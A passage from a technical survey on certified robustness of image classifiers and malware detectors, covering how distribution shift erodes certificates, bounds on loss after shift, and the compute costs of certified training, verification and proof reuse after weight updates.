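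The operator cannot tell from a log of this kind whether a certified answer is right. If a new type of malware looks like ordinary office software, the detector may classify it as harmless by a large majority, and the average radius will go up. A rise in abstentions is also ambiguous, because it may come from harder inputs, a dirty lens, or an attacker deliberately pushing votes towards a tie. Finding out requires labels, but labelling and certifying 400 randomly chosen inputs is enough to estimate certified accuracy to within about five percentage points.

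### Smoothed classifiers on corrupted photographs

Fog and poor lighting change a picture far more than a typical certificate allows. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of its range moves the image an l2 distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 around the original therefore does not cover the brighter version, which needs its own certificate.

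Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how such changes affect certified radii. They trained smoothed classifiers on clean images and computed certificates for corrupted test images. The standard corruption sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain 15 types, such as noise, blur, fog, frost and compression, at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, so the experiment isolates a change in the inputs. Five types, including fog, frost and changes in brightness, alter broad areas of the picture instead of fine detail. The table gives the average certified radius (ACR) for three training methods.

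| Training method | CIFAR-10: clean | All corruptions | Broad corruptions | ImageNet: clean | All corruptions | Broad corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.155 |
| Gaussian noise with a consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.220 |
| FourierMix with a consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.239 |

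With plain Gaussian training, the corruptions cut the average certified radius (ACR) by 21% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on ImageNet. The broad corruptions cut it by 74% on ImageNet.

Sun and colleagues trace the weakness to the training noise. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, whereas natural images are strongest at low frequencies, which make up their large smooth areas. Relative to the image, the noise is therefore strongest in the fine detail, so the network mainly learns to ignore changes there. To check this, they added patterns of a single frequency and fixed size to CIFAR-10 images. Coarse patterns reduced the ACR below 0.3 for all three established training methods they examined, while fine patterns reduced it much less.

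The proposed remedy, FourierMix, trains on images with random changes at every frequency and adds a penalty for inconsistent predictions. It raised the ACR on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to the level that plain training achieves on clean ones. However, most of the improvement came from the consistency penalty, which did almost as well on ImageNet with ordinary noise. Even the best ImageNet model lost 47% of its ACR on corrupted images.

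These averages do not show how much certified accuracy was left at any particular radius. Because ACR counts a wrong answer as zero, a lower average could come from new errors, from smaller radii on images the model still classified correctly, or from both. The corruptions were probably not too hard in themselves, since networks trained to resist attacks kept high accuracy under attack on the same images.

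Another approach is to certify a model against the drift. If engineers can describe a change such as shearing (slanting the picture) by a number, a verifier can check every version of an image up to a chosen limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tries this on ordinarily trained classifiers, with 100 correctly classified images for each type of change and up to 20 minutes per image. For shear, the verifier certified 76 images at a size of 0.1 but only 4 at 0.2. Some of the other 96 may be robust, since the verifier could have run out of time. The method also covers only changes that engineers have modeled.

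### Malware detectors over months and years

Malware changes faster than photographs because its authors rewrite it to escape detection. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, collected Windows malware from March to December 2024. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

Detectors that work well on malware from their training period get much worse at catching malware as the time since training grows, according to *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android software covering many years. Their false alarm rates stay low, probably because harmless apps change less, so an operator who mainly hears about false alarms might not notice the decline. A certifiable detector could even issue certificates for some of the malware it misses.

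Some certifiable malware detectors use a method related to randomized smoothing. They cut a program into chunks of fixed size, classify each chunk and take a majority vote. An attacker who alters a few chunks can change only those chunks' votes. If 80 of 100 chunks vote "malicious", for example, changing the contents of any 29 chunks cannot change the result. Computing the certificate requires no random sampling.

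Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors, including certifiable ones, in *EXE-Bench*. They trained every detector on the same data and tested it on programs collected five years later, in four-month windows. Detectors based on hand-designed features did best on almost every measure. Most deep networks excelled only right after deployment. The benchmark scores detection over time separately from resistance to attacks, and it does not measure certified accuracy.

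Tests of certifiable detectors can ignore changes over time. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) built a smoothed detector that classifies 50 altered copies of a program's features, each with a random fifth of the feature groups set to zero and noise added to some of the rest. They used 80% of their programs for training and 20% for testing, with the same share of malware in both sets, so the test set contains neither later malware nor a different class mix. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* cites earlier work showing that unrealistic timing and class proportions inflate the results of Android malware detectors. They could also inflate a smoothed detector's certified results. A better design would train on one period and report certified accuracy separately for each later month.

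### A bound on the loss after a shift

Testing on later data reveals the damage only afterwards. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound that an operator can compute before any new labels arrive:

new expected loss ≤ old expected loss + sensitivity × transport distance.

The loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 for each answer. Sensitivity is a Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input. The operator calculates it by multiplying the loss function's Lipschitz constant by the model's. The transport distance is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to be distributed like the new ones.

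The bound follows from these definitions. Moving an input by d changes its expected loss by at most d times the sensitivity. The average move in the optimal transport plan equals the transport distance, so the average change in expected loss is at most that distance times the sensitivity.

Suppose the old loss is 0.30 and the sensitivity is 2. If the transport distance is 0.05, the new loss is at most 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.40. At a distance of 0.35, the bound reaches 1.0 and is uninformative, because the loss never exceeds 1.

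With a single input variable, the operator can compute the distance between two equal-sized samples by sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the differences. If the old values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the new ones are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.7, the differences are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, so the distance is about 0.067. A bound for all future inputs also needs an allowance for sampling error, and Gokavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that this allowance depends on the number of dimensions.

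The bound requires that only the inputs shift, with the distribution of correct answers for each input staying the same. Without that assumption, a perfect model's loss can go from 0 to 1 while the inputs hardly move, because every correct answer could flip. The bound also requires a valid upper limit on the model's Lipschitz constant and a transport distance that is known or safely overestimated.

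For images, it is hard to meet these conditions and still get a useful bound. If every CIFAR-10 image becomes brighter by a tenth of the range, the transport distance is about 5.5. With an old loss of 0.30, the bound exceeds 1 for any sensitivity above 0.13. The bound is more promising for models with a few well-understood inputs.

The bound concerns ordinary loss and does not carry over directly to certified accuracy. Counting an answer as simply right or wrong makes the loss jump at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A related argument does work for certificates. If an input has a certified radius of r + t and moves by at most t, the model's answer is still constant within r of its new position. Let ρ be the average length of the moves. At most a share ρ/t of the inputs can then move further than t, since otherwise the average would exceed ρ. Provided that no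 move changes an input's correct answer,

new certified accuracy at r ≥ old certified accuracy at (r + t) − ρ/t.

For instance, if the old certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 60% and the inputs move by 0.02 on average, taking t = 0.25 guarantees at least 52% at radius 0.25. The operator accepts a smaller radius to get a guarantee that still holds after a small drift. For a change as large as fog, this inequality, like the bound on the loss, gives no useful guarantee.

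### Stale guarantees in selective prediction

Reweighting and monitoring have been tested directly in a neighbouring field, selective prediction. A selective predictor answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves the case to a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies guarantees that a required share of the predictor's answers, typically 90%, is correct. The paper calls such a guarantee a certificate, though it is unrelated to adversarial robustness. Like certified accuracy, the guarantee describes a population of inputs and can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

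Researchers trained five models to sort requests to a digital assistant by intent, then raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30%. Under the old threshold, only 75.3% of the answers were correct, below the 90% target. Reweighting the calibration data with the true new class frequencies raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, it answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right, which still missed the target.

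Changing which answers were correct did more damage. The researchers turned some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs, so there was no input shift for reweighting to correct. At 5% severity, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, with the system answering 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

Monitoring was slow even with some labels. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic, and within 2,000 probes it detected only 11.3% of shifts with a severity of 2.5%. Small changes take so long to find because detecting them requires many labelled answers. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change needs about 540 labelled answers to tell an error rate of 7.5% from one of 5%. If the operator labels one request in twenty, the system answers almost 11,000 requests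 before the test has enough labels.

Operators of certified classifiers can expect similar difficulties. Reweighting the certified accuracy of each class is exact only if the new class frequencies are known, and errors in estimating them carry over into the result. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct for changes in which labels are correct for the same inputs. Unlike the threshold in selective prediction, the individual certificates need no adjustment when class frequencies or correct labels change.

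### Retraining for drift

When performance falls too far, the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. Retraining changes the weights, which invalidates any certificates that survived the drift unless the change is small enough to keep them valid under the margin rule. The new model may also be less robust than the old one.

*REPLICANT* (2026) measures that loss with attacks on Android malware detectors over three years. Detectors that were hardened against the attacks and then not updated let through only 0.1% of the altered malware, but their F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, averaged only 29.5 out of 100. Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled programs raised the score to 47.9, but 19.4% of the attacks succeeded. Repeating the hardening in each monthly update gave a score of 49.0 and an attack success rate of 0.6%. The attack strategies stayed fixed, so an attacker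 who adapts to each new model would probably do better.

Li and colleagues updated a malware detector every month with 500 newly labelled programs and tested it on the next month's malware. An ordinary update took 0.24 hours. Most robust updates took 3 to 4.5 times as long, and one that also generated attacks on all the older training malware took 76.8 times as long. The best robust detectors trained against feature changes of up to 2/255 cut the success rate of such attacks from 100% to between 2% and 5%. With changes of up to 8/255, attacks still succeeded against one of them 70% of the time on average, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The attack tests used only malware that every model had detected before the attack. Certified accuracy is stricter because it also counts malware missed without any attack as errors.

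Sun and colleagues mention methods that adapt a network automatically by recomputing its normalisation statistics, the averages it uses to rescale values between layers, from the test data. If a deployed network keeps doing this, the function it computes changes with the incoming data, and a certificate issued earlier may no longer apply. An operator who relies on certificates should freeze these statistics and treat any change to them as a new version of the model.

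## What certified training and certification cost from scratch

Building a replacement for a certified model from scratch can require training the network, searching for good training settings, certifying the test set and, in some systems, certifying inputs as they arrive. The step that takes the most compute depends on the type of certificate. A Lipschitz-bounded network takes a lot of compute to train and almost none to certify. With branch and bound or smoothing, certifying the finished model can take much longer than training it.

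### What slows training down

In ordinary training, the network processes a batch of images forward and then backward to work out how to change its weights, which takes time T. Adversarial training first attacks the batch in M steps, each of which needs another forward and backward pass, so it takes (M + 1)T. Mao and colleagues give the times for certified training. Interval bounds take 2T, because the network has to compute a lower and an upper bound for every value. CROWN-IBP, which computes tighter bounds at the output, takes 4T. Methods that combine interval bounds with an attack, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, take (M + 2)T.

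The amount of computation the combined methods need therefore depends mostly on the number of attack steps. Melis and colleagues used eight steps for their CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, so each batch took about ten times as much computation as in ordinary training. At 8/255 they used one step, and each batch took about three times as much. On a slice of an Nvidia A100 data-centre processor, the 2/255 network trained in 7.4 hours with 160 passes over the data, while the 8/255 network took only 4.4 hours with 240 passes. A network for TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, took 25 hours.

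A few methods also get slower as the number of classes grows. TAPS trains the first part of a network with interval bounds and attacks the second part separately for each class. If the two parts take equal time and the attack has one step, the formula that Melis and colleagues list gives 11T for ten classes and 201T for 200 classes.

For smoothed classifiers, adding noise to the training images adds little training time, but the methods that produce larger certified radii have been much slower. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati timed three of these methods in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022), training ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 with a single V100 GPU. SmoothAdv took 46.20 times as long as ordinary training, MACER 20.86 times and SmoothMix 4.97 times. SmoothAdv is the slowest because it attacks the smoothed classifier throughout training. MACER uses no attack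 and instead maximises an approximation of the certified radius. If ordinary training took five hours, SmoothAdv would take almost ten days and SmoothMix about one. Training from an existing robust model can avoid much of this slowdown.

Developers can now avoid most of the special training by placing a ready-made diffusion model, which removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. Certification then takes more computation, because every noisy copy of an image has to pass through both models. The CIFAR-10 system tested in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) has a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

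Lipschitz-bounded networks need special layers, which can be slow. One earlier design, BRONet, computes convolutions with Fourier transforms, which require complex-number arithmetic in both the forward and backward pass. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report in *LipNeXt* (2026) that their much larger networks train at about the same throughput as predecessors like BRONet.

These networks also need a lot of training data. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 15 points takes eight times as much data and, with the same number of passes, eight times as much training computation. Generated images can supply the data and have added up to eight points in some cases, but with diminishing returns. The best CIFAR-10 model for robustness against attacks, without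 certificates, used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. According to the scaling law fitted to such models, reaching their plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more.

### Searching for good settings

Many settings affect the result of certified training, including the learning rate, the relative weight of the attack and the bounds, and how quickly the perturbation grows to full size during training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, recorded how long a thorough search of these settings takes. They tried 300 combinations for each method and task, then ran α,β-CROWN on the most promising networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives their figures for MTL-IBP on a seven-layer network, in hours on one H100,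 Nvidia's successor to the A100.

| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trial in the search | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Whole search | 237 | 340 | 1,577 |
| Verifying one finalist | 132 | 33 | 104 |
| Verifying all finalists | 1,315 | 391 | 208 |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search and verification together take 1,552 hours, or about 65 days, on one processor. More processors shorten the search only up to a point, because it consists of three independent runs of 100 trials, and within each run the settings for each trial depend on the results of earlier ones. With one processor per run, the TinyImageNet search would still take about 22 days.

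Careful tuning can raise both certified and ordinary accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues tried up to 250 settings for SABR and reached 20.96% certified accuracy and 30.58% ordinary accuracy. The wider search by Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR network with 27.42% certified accuracy and 42.10% ordinary accuracy.

It also showed that a slower training method does not always certify many more images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, interval bounds alone certified up to 35.35% of images, almost as many as MTL-IBP's 35.74%, and the search took less than half as long. At 2/255 the gap was much wider, with 55.99% for interval bounds and 64.61% for MTL-IBP.

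These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom of choosing settings on the test set. When they used a separate validation set, every method did worse at 2/255. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also tuned on the evaluation data. An operator should choose settings without using the test images, and expect slightly lower certified accuracy than the published figures.

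Branch and bound is too slow to run on all 300 networks, so the search ranked them using bounds that are faster to compute. On average, this ranking agreed fairly well with the final one (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. This faster ranking can therefore pick the wrong network, and verifying several top-ranked networks in full is safer.

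An operator who retrains the same architecture on similar data can probably keep the old settings without repeating the search. A change in the required radius is a better reason to search again. For example, CROWN-IBP has a setting that controls how much it relies on the tighter bounds at the end of training, and the best values were close to 1 at a radius of 2/255 and close to 0 at 8/255.

### Verifying the test set

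Verification takes longest on images that are hard to either attack or certify. Melis and colleagues skipped every image that the network misclassified, attacked the rest, and tried bounds that required more and more computation on those that withstood the attack. They used branch and bound last, with a limit of 400 seconds. Certifying the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 took 73 hours, ten times as long as training it.

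About half of that time may have produced no certificates. This network's accuracy under attack is 3.31 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy, so 331 of the 10,000 test images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. If each of them used its full 400 seconds, they account for 37 of the 73 hours.

Shortening the time limit is therefore the easiest way to save time. Kaulen and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and found almost the same set of best networks. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the total time fell from about 1,300 hours to 208, a sixfold reduction, although the paper describes it as more than tenfold. Certified accuracy rises a little with longer limits, so they suggest using short limits to choose a network and long ones to measure its final certified accuracy. An operator comparing an old model with a new one should use the same limit for both.

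Branch and bound helps much more at a perturbation distance of 2/255 than at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues cite earlier results for MTL-IBP in which fast bounds alone certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, while complete verification certified 63.24%. At 8/255 the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. Networks trained for the larger distance depend more on interval bounds during training, so fast bounds already certify most of the images that complete verification can. This is also why verification at 8/255 took a quarter as long as at 2/255.

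Verification time depends more on the training method than on the size of the network. With a limit of 300 seconds, five-layer MTL-IBP networks averaged 9.3 seconds per image and wide seven-layer ones averaged 14.0, although the search for the wide networks took 3.6 times as much compute. Melis and colleagues could not verify the ordinary adversarially trained network on any of ten images. Checking it on all 7,241 images that survived attack, at 1,000 seconds each, would take 84 days and might certify almost nothing.

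In De Palma's experiments, training and verification took longer on the larger data set. Training took about 5 hours on CIFAR-10 and about 4 days on ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Verification, limited to 600 seconds per image, took from under 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about 12 days for the reduced ImageNet. Each run used one graphics processor, but the processors ranged from a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017, to an A100, so the hardware may explain part of the difference. Verification on the reduced ImageNet averaged about 21 seconds per image across 50,000 evaluation images, including the more than 70% that the network misclassified and the verifier could skip.

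### Counting the noisy copies

The time needed to compute a smoothing certificate is easier to predict, because it is the number of noisy copies multiplied by the time for one run of the model. Certifying 10,000 images with 100,000 copies each takes a billion runs, or about 28 hours at an assumed 10,000 runs a second.

Larger models are much slower than that. Sun and colleagues took 14.07 seconds to run 10,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image through the denoiser and classifier on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, about 710 copies a second, the billion runs would take 16 days. Smoothing a regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, takes a similar amount of time. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports 5 to 10 seconds per certificate with 10,000 copies on an A100, most of it spent on sampling.

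Using fewer copies saves time in proportion but reduces the radius. Suppose all n copies receive the same label. If the label's true share of the votes were p, the chance of a unanimous result would be pⁿ. The 99.9% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is one in a thousand:

p = 0.001^(1/n)

In Cohen and colleagues' standard set-up, the cap is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies. For 10,000 copies, the bound is 0.99931 and the cap falls to 3.20σ.

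| Noisy copies | Radius, unanimous vote | Radius, 90% of votes | Time per input at 710 copies a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ | 1.4 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ | 14 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ | 141 seconds |

Cutting the number of noisy copies per input from 100,000 to 10,000 shrinks the certified radius by 16% for an input whose copies all get the same label, but by only about 3% for an input where 90% of them do. The effect on certified accuracy therefore depends on the radius the application requires. With σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified falls from 0.95 to 0.80, so certified accuracy at radius 0.9 drops to zero, while at 0.5 it may hardly change. Operators who have kept an earlier model's predictions on these copies can sometimes certify a new model with fewer copies.

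### Certifying live inputs

Systems that handle certified and uncertified inputs differently, for instance by sending uncertified ones to a person, must try to certify every input. A smoothed classifier can predict a label from about 100 noisy copies of an input, which would take 0.14 seconds on the system that Sun and colleagues timed. Certifying the prediction with 10,000 copies would take 100 times as long, or about 14 seconds, so an operator would need about 14 of the graphics cards used in that system to certify one input per second.

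A live system has to answer in time, so the worst-case certification time matters as well as the average. Sun and colleagues' method, which chooses a noise level for each input, takes 22.58 seconds per input. An older method, Multiscale, averages 20.21 seconds, but it repeats the certification at other noise levels if an input's radius is small, and takes about 42 seconds when it needs three rounds.

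Complete verification is even less suitable. The MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 averaged 47 seconds per test image on an H100, and a hard image could take the full 1,000 seconds allowed. The average would probably be higher on live traffic, because the verifier cannot skip misclassified inputs when the correct labels are unknown. Using only fast bounds would be practical, but it would lose the 12 percentage points of certified accuracy that branch and bound adds at this distance. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should train networks that can be verified with little compute instead of relying on increasingly long time limits.

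A Lipschitz-bounded network needs no extra runs for live inputs. The operator only has to recompute the bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants when the weights change. This took Murray 19.5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, whereas an earlier method using exact fractions took tens of hours and gave practically the same bounds.

### Time, memory and parallelism

| | Bound propagation with branch and bound | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded networks |
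|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 to 10 times ordinary training for common methods | From about 1 to 46 times, depending on the method | Special layers, and large gains from extra data |
| Certifying one input | Under a second to the time limit | Fixed by the number of copies | One ordinary run |
| Memory for certification | High, for the many cases in a split query | Enough to run the model on a batch | Enough to run the model |
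| Parallelism | Across images, and across the cases of one image | Across images and copies, with almost no coordination | Across images |

Memory constrains branch and bound because the verifier processes many cases of a query at once. On an H100, Kaulen and colleagues could fit 1,024 cases together for a CIFAR-10 network but only 16 for a TinyImageNet one. Verification also needs more main memory than training. De Palma allowed 10 GB for training runs and 100 GB for verification.

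Parallel hardware shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the total work. Eight processors would cut the 28-hour smoothing run to three and a half hours. A verification run also divides well across images, but it takes at least as long as its slowest image.

### The largest certified models and the accuracy they give up

By 2026, certified image classifiers had reached about a billion parameters. The *LipNeXt* networks are the largest Lipschitz-bounded ones. On ImageNet, they beat earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks by 8% at an l2 radius of 1 and by 3% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Their accuracy kept rising as Hu and co-authors made them wider or deeper. At a fixed size of a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

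Sun and colleagues used smoothing to certify an ImageNet system with a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier. Networks that rely on bound propagation are far smaller, typically with seven layers, and De Palma's ImageNet certificates cover only downscaled images.

| Task | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
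| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, l-infinity 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, l-infinity 1/255 | De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| ImageNet, l2 0.5, smoothed with σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet, l2 1.0, smoothed with σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.4% |

The two ImageNet tasks use different distances and image sizes, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. Among smoothing methods, the result at radius 0.5 has improved from the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019.

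SortNet, a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 that Melis and colleagues list. It certifies 40.39% of images, compared with 35.84% for their own network. On TinyImageNet, SortNet certifies only 18.18%.

De Palma compared the ordinary accuracy of certified networks with that of adversarially trained networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the certified networks scored 81.55% against 88.23% at 2/255, and 55.13% against 78.16% at 8/255. They were 3.4 points less accurate on TinyImageNet and 12.1 points less accurate on the reduced ImageNet. For an application that needs the larger distance, this loss may be a bigger obstacle than the computing time, because it affects accuracy on ordinary inputs for as long as the model is in use.

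With smoothing, ordinary accuracy falls as the noise increases. When Sun and colleagues doubled the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1.0 on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 74.4% to 56.0%. Certified accuracy rose from zero to 24.0% at radius 2 but fell from 64.4% to 47.8% at radius 0.5. Choosing the noise for each input reduced this trade-off but did not remove it. After further training of the classifier, this method had an ordinary accuracy of 74.0% and certified accuracy of 17.0% at radius 2, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.6%, compared with 64.4% for a fixed σ of 0.5.

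## Reusing a deterministic proof after the weights change

Certifying Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took 73 hours. After a small update, such as rounding the weights to 16 bits, certifying the network from scratch would repeat most of that work. A verifier can save the bounds it computed inside the old network and the tree of cases into which it split each hard query. Both can shorten the new proof, although neither proves anything about the new weights.

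### Saving the bounds inside the network

An update is easiest to handle when it changes only the last layer. Suppose a verifier has shown that, for every input within the certified distance, one hidden value h₁ lies in [1, 2] and another, h₂, lies in [0, 1]. If the winning class leads by h₁ − 0.5h₂, the lead is at least 0.5. Now suppose fine-tuning changes this formula to h₁ − 0.8h₂. The hidden ranges still hold because the earlier layers are frozen, so the new lead is at least 0.2, and the verifier does not need to run again.

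Early work on continuous verification, which keeps a safety proof up to date as a network changes, relied on simple cases of this kind. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes two examples. Cheng and Yan reused interval bounds for fully connected networks, with requirements that concerned only the last linear layer. Wei and Liu studied fairly small networks in which only the last layer had changed.

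Most updates change every layer, so the old ranges no longer hold. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, handle such updates with a tool called FANC. It works with templates. A template is a box of hidden values at one layer, deliberately wider than the old ranges, for which the verifier has proved that the later layers always give the right answer. A proof about the new network then needs two checks:

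- The new early layers map every allowed input into the box.
- The new later layers give the right answer everywhere in the box.

The verifier repeats the check on the early layers for every query, but it checks the later layers only once per template.

In the paper's toy example, the first layer computes 5x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₁ − 5x₂, and the template allows [0.5, 3.5] for the first value and [−2, 1] for the second. A query with x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4] produces the ranges [1.5, 2.5] and [−2, −1], which fit inside the template. Two other queries, which produce [1, 2] with [−1, 0] and [2.25, 2.75] with [−0.5, 0], also fit, so verifying the template once through the later layers verifies all three queries.

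Suppose an update changes the second formula to 5x₁ − 5.5x₂. The first query's second range becomes [−2.2, −1.15], which extends outside the template. To make such misses less likely, FANC runs the unperturbed input through the old and new networks, finds the hidden values that changed, and widens the template in those few directions before checking it on the new network. If a query still doesn't fit, the verifier analyzes the remaining layers as usual, so FANC certifies as many queries as the verifier it is built on.

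Templates save time only if many queries share them. An attacker who can alter any 2 × 2 patch of a 28 × 28 digit has 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions, and each one is a separate query. An ordinary l-infinity certificate needs only one query per image, and passing that query through the early layers and one template through the later ones takes about as long as verifying the query directly. FANC therefore helps certify robustness to patches, changes to a few pixels, rotation and brightening, but it does little for the l-infinity certificates that take so long to compute.

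Ugare and colleagues compared FANC with DeepZ, a fast but incomplete verifier, on networks of four architectures trained for robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On networks quantized to 16-bit floating-point, 16-bit integer or 8-bit integer formats, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ, with a median of 1.55. On networks with 10% to 90% of their weights pruned, which they tested only against patches, it was up to 2.8 times as fast, with a median of 1.48. At the median speedup for quantized networks, FANC would take about six and a half hours to do what takes DeepZ ten.

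### When templates slow the verifier down

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup. Suppose a network has L layers of equal cost, the template sits at layer k, and a share ρ of the queries fit inside it. Each of those queries skips L − k layers. Let c be the overhead per query, as a share of the cost of verifying it without templates. Then

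speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

The overhead is the time to build the templates, divided among all the queries, plus the time to compare each query with them. The table gives the speedup for seven layers with an overhead of 10%.

| Share of queries that match | Template at layer 2 | Template at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 60% | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 2.19 | 1.19 |

The templates make verification slower when the match rate is 10%. The break-even match rate is higher at layer 5 (35%) than at layer 2 (14%) because a match at a later layer saves less work.

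Das and colleagues varied the query and kept the weights fixed, as did Fischer and colleagues in the earlier work on shared certificates. That work introduced templates and sped up verification by a factor of up to 2.9. The formula should also hold after a weight update if it includes the overhead of checking each template on the new weights. With one template and 729 queries, this check adds only about 0.1%, so the match rate is the larger uncertainty.

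Low match rates come mainly from unstable neurons. A ReLU is unstable if its input range includes both positive and negative numbers, which forces the verifier to approximate its output. A neuron that is unstable in any query inside a template is also unstable in the template, because the template is at least as wide as the query. Suppose ten queries each leave 20 of a layer's 200 neurons unstable. The template may need only 20 unstable neurons if they are the same 20 every time, but if each query has a different 20, all 200 are unstable in the template and the verifier will probably fail to prove anything about it.

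How often this happens depends heavily on training. Das and colleagues compared networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. At layer 2 on MNIST, one template matched roughly 80% of the queries on a network trained with TAPS, but under 60% on one trained to resist patches. Match rates were generally lower after ordinary or adversarial training than after certified training, which favours operators who already use certified training. Stable neurons do not guarantee matches. On CIFAR-10, the early layers of the networks with ordinary and adversarial training had many neurons that were stable across queries, but few queries matched, probably because the neurons' ranges did not line up.

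The paper's tool, FastCert, first estimates the match rate. For each image, it tries one, two or four templates at each promising layer on a sample of 200 queries. It keeps the layers that beat the break-even rate and switches templates off if none do. Compared with an older policy that always puts one template at layers 2 and 3, FastCert was faster in 46 of 48 configurations, by a factor of 1.13 on average.

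Some individual differences were larger than the average. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the fixed templates matched 0.5% of queries and slowed verification to 0.91 times its normal speed. FastCert found layers where 88.7% matched, and verification ran 1.17 times as fast as without templates. Where templates were no use, the fixed policy slowed verification by 10.1% on average and FastCert slowed it by 1.6%. These tests used up to 75,000 queries per image, so the 200 trial queries added almost nothing to the total time. With only a few hundred queries per image, the same trial would cancel out much of the time saved.

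### Saving the tree of cases

For l-infinity certificates, branch and bound takes most of the time, so it makes more sense to save the tree of cases. Each split divides a case by whether the input to a particular ReLU is negative. The cases at the ends of the branches, called leaves, cover every possibility whatever the weights are, so if the verifier proves all of them for the new network, the proof is complete. The similarity of the two networks affects only how long this takes.

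Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that reuses the old network's proof to verify the updated one. In their worked example, the verifier cannot prove the whole query on the old network, so it splits it four times. This produces a tree of nine nodes, each of which takes one call to the bounding procedure. The proof succeeds at the five leaves and fails at the other four nodes. Those four will probably fail again on the updated network, so IVAN skips them and starts the new proof at the leaves, which takes five calls instead of nine.

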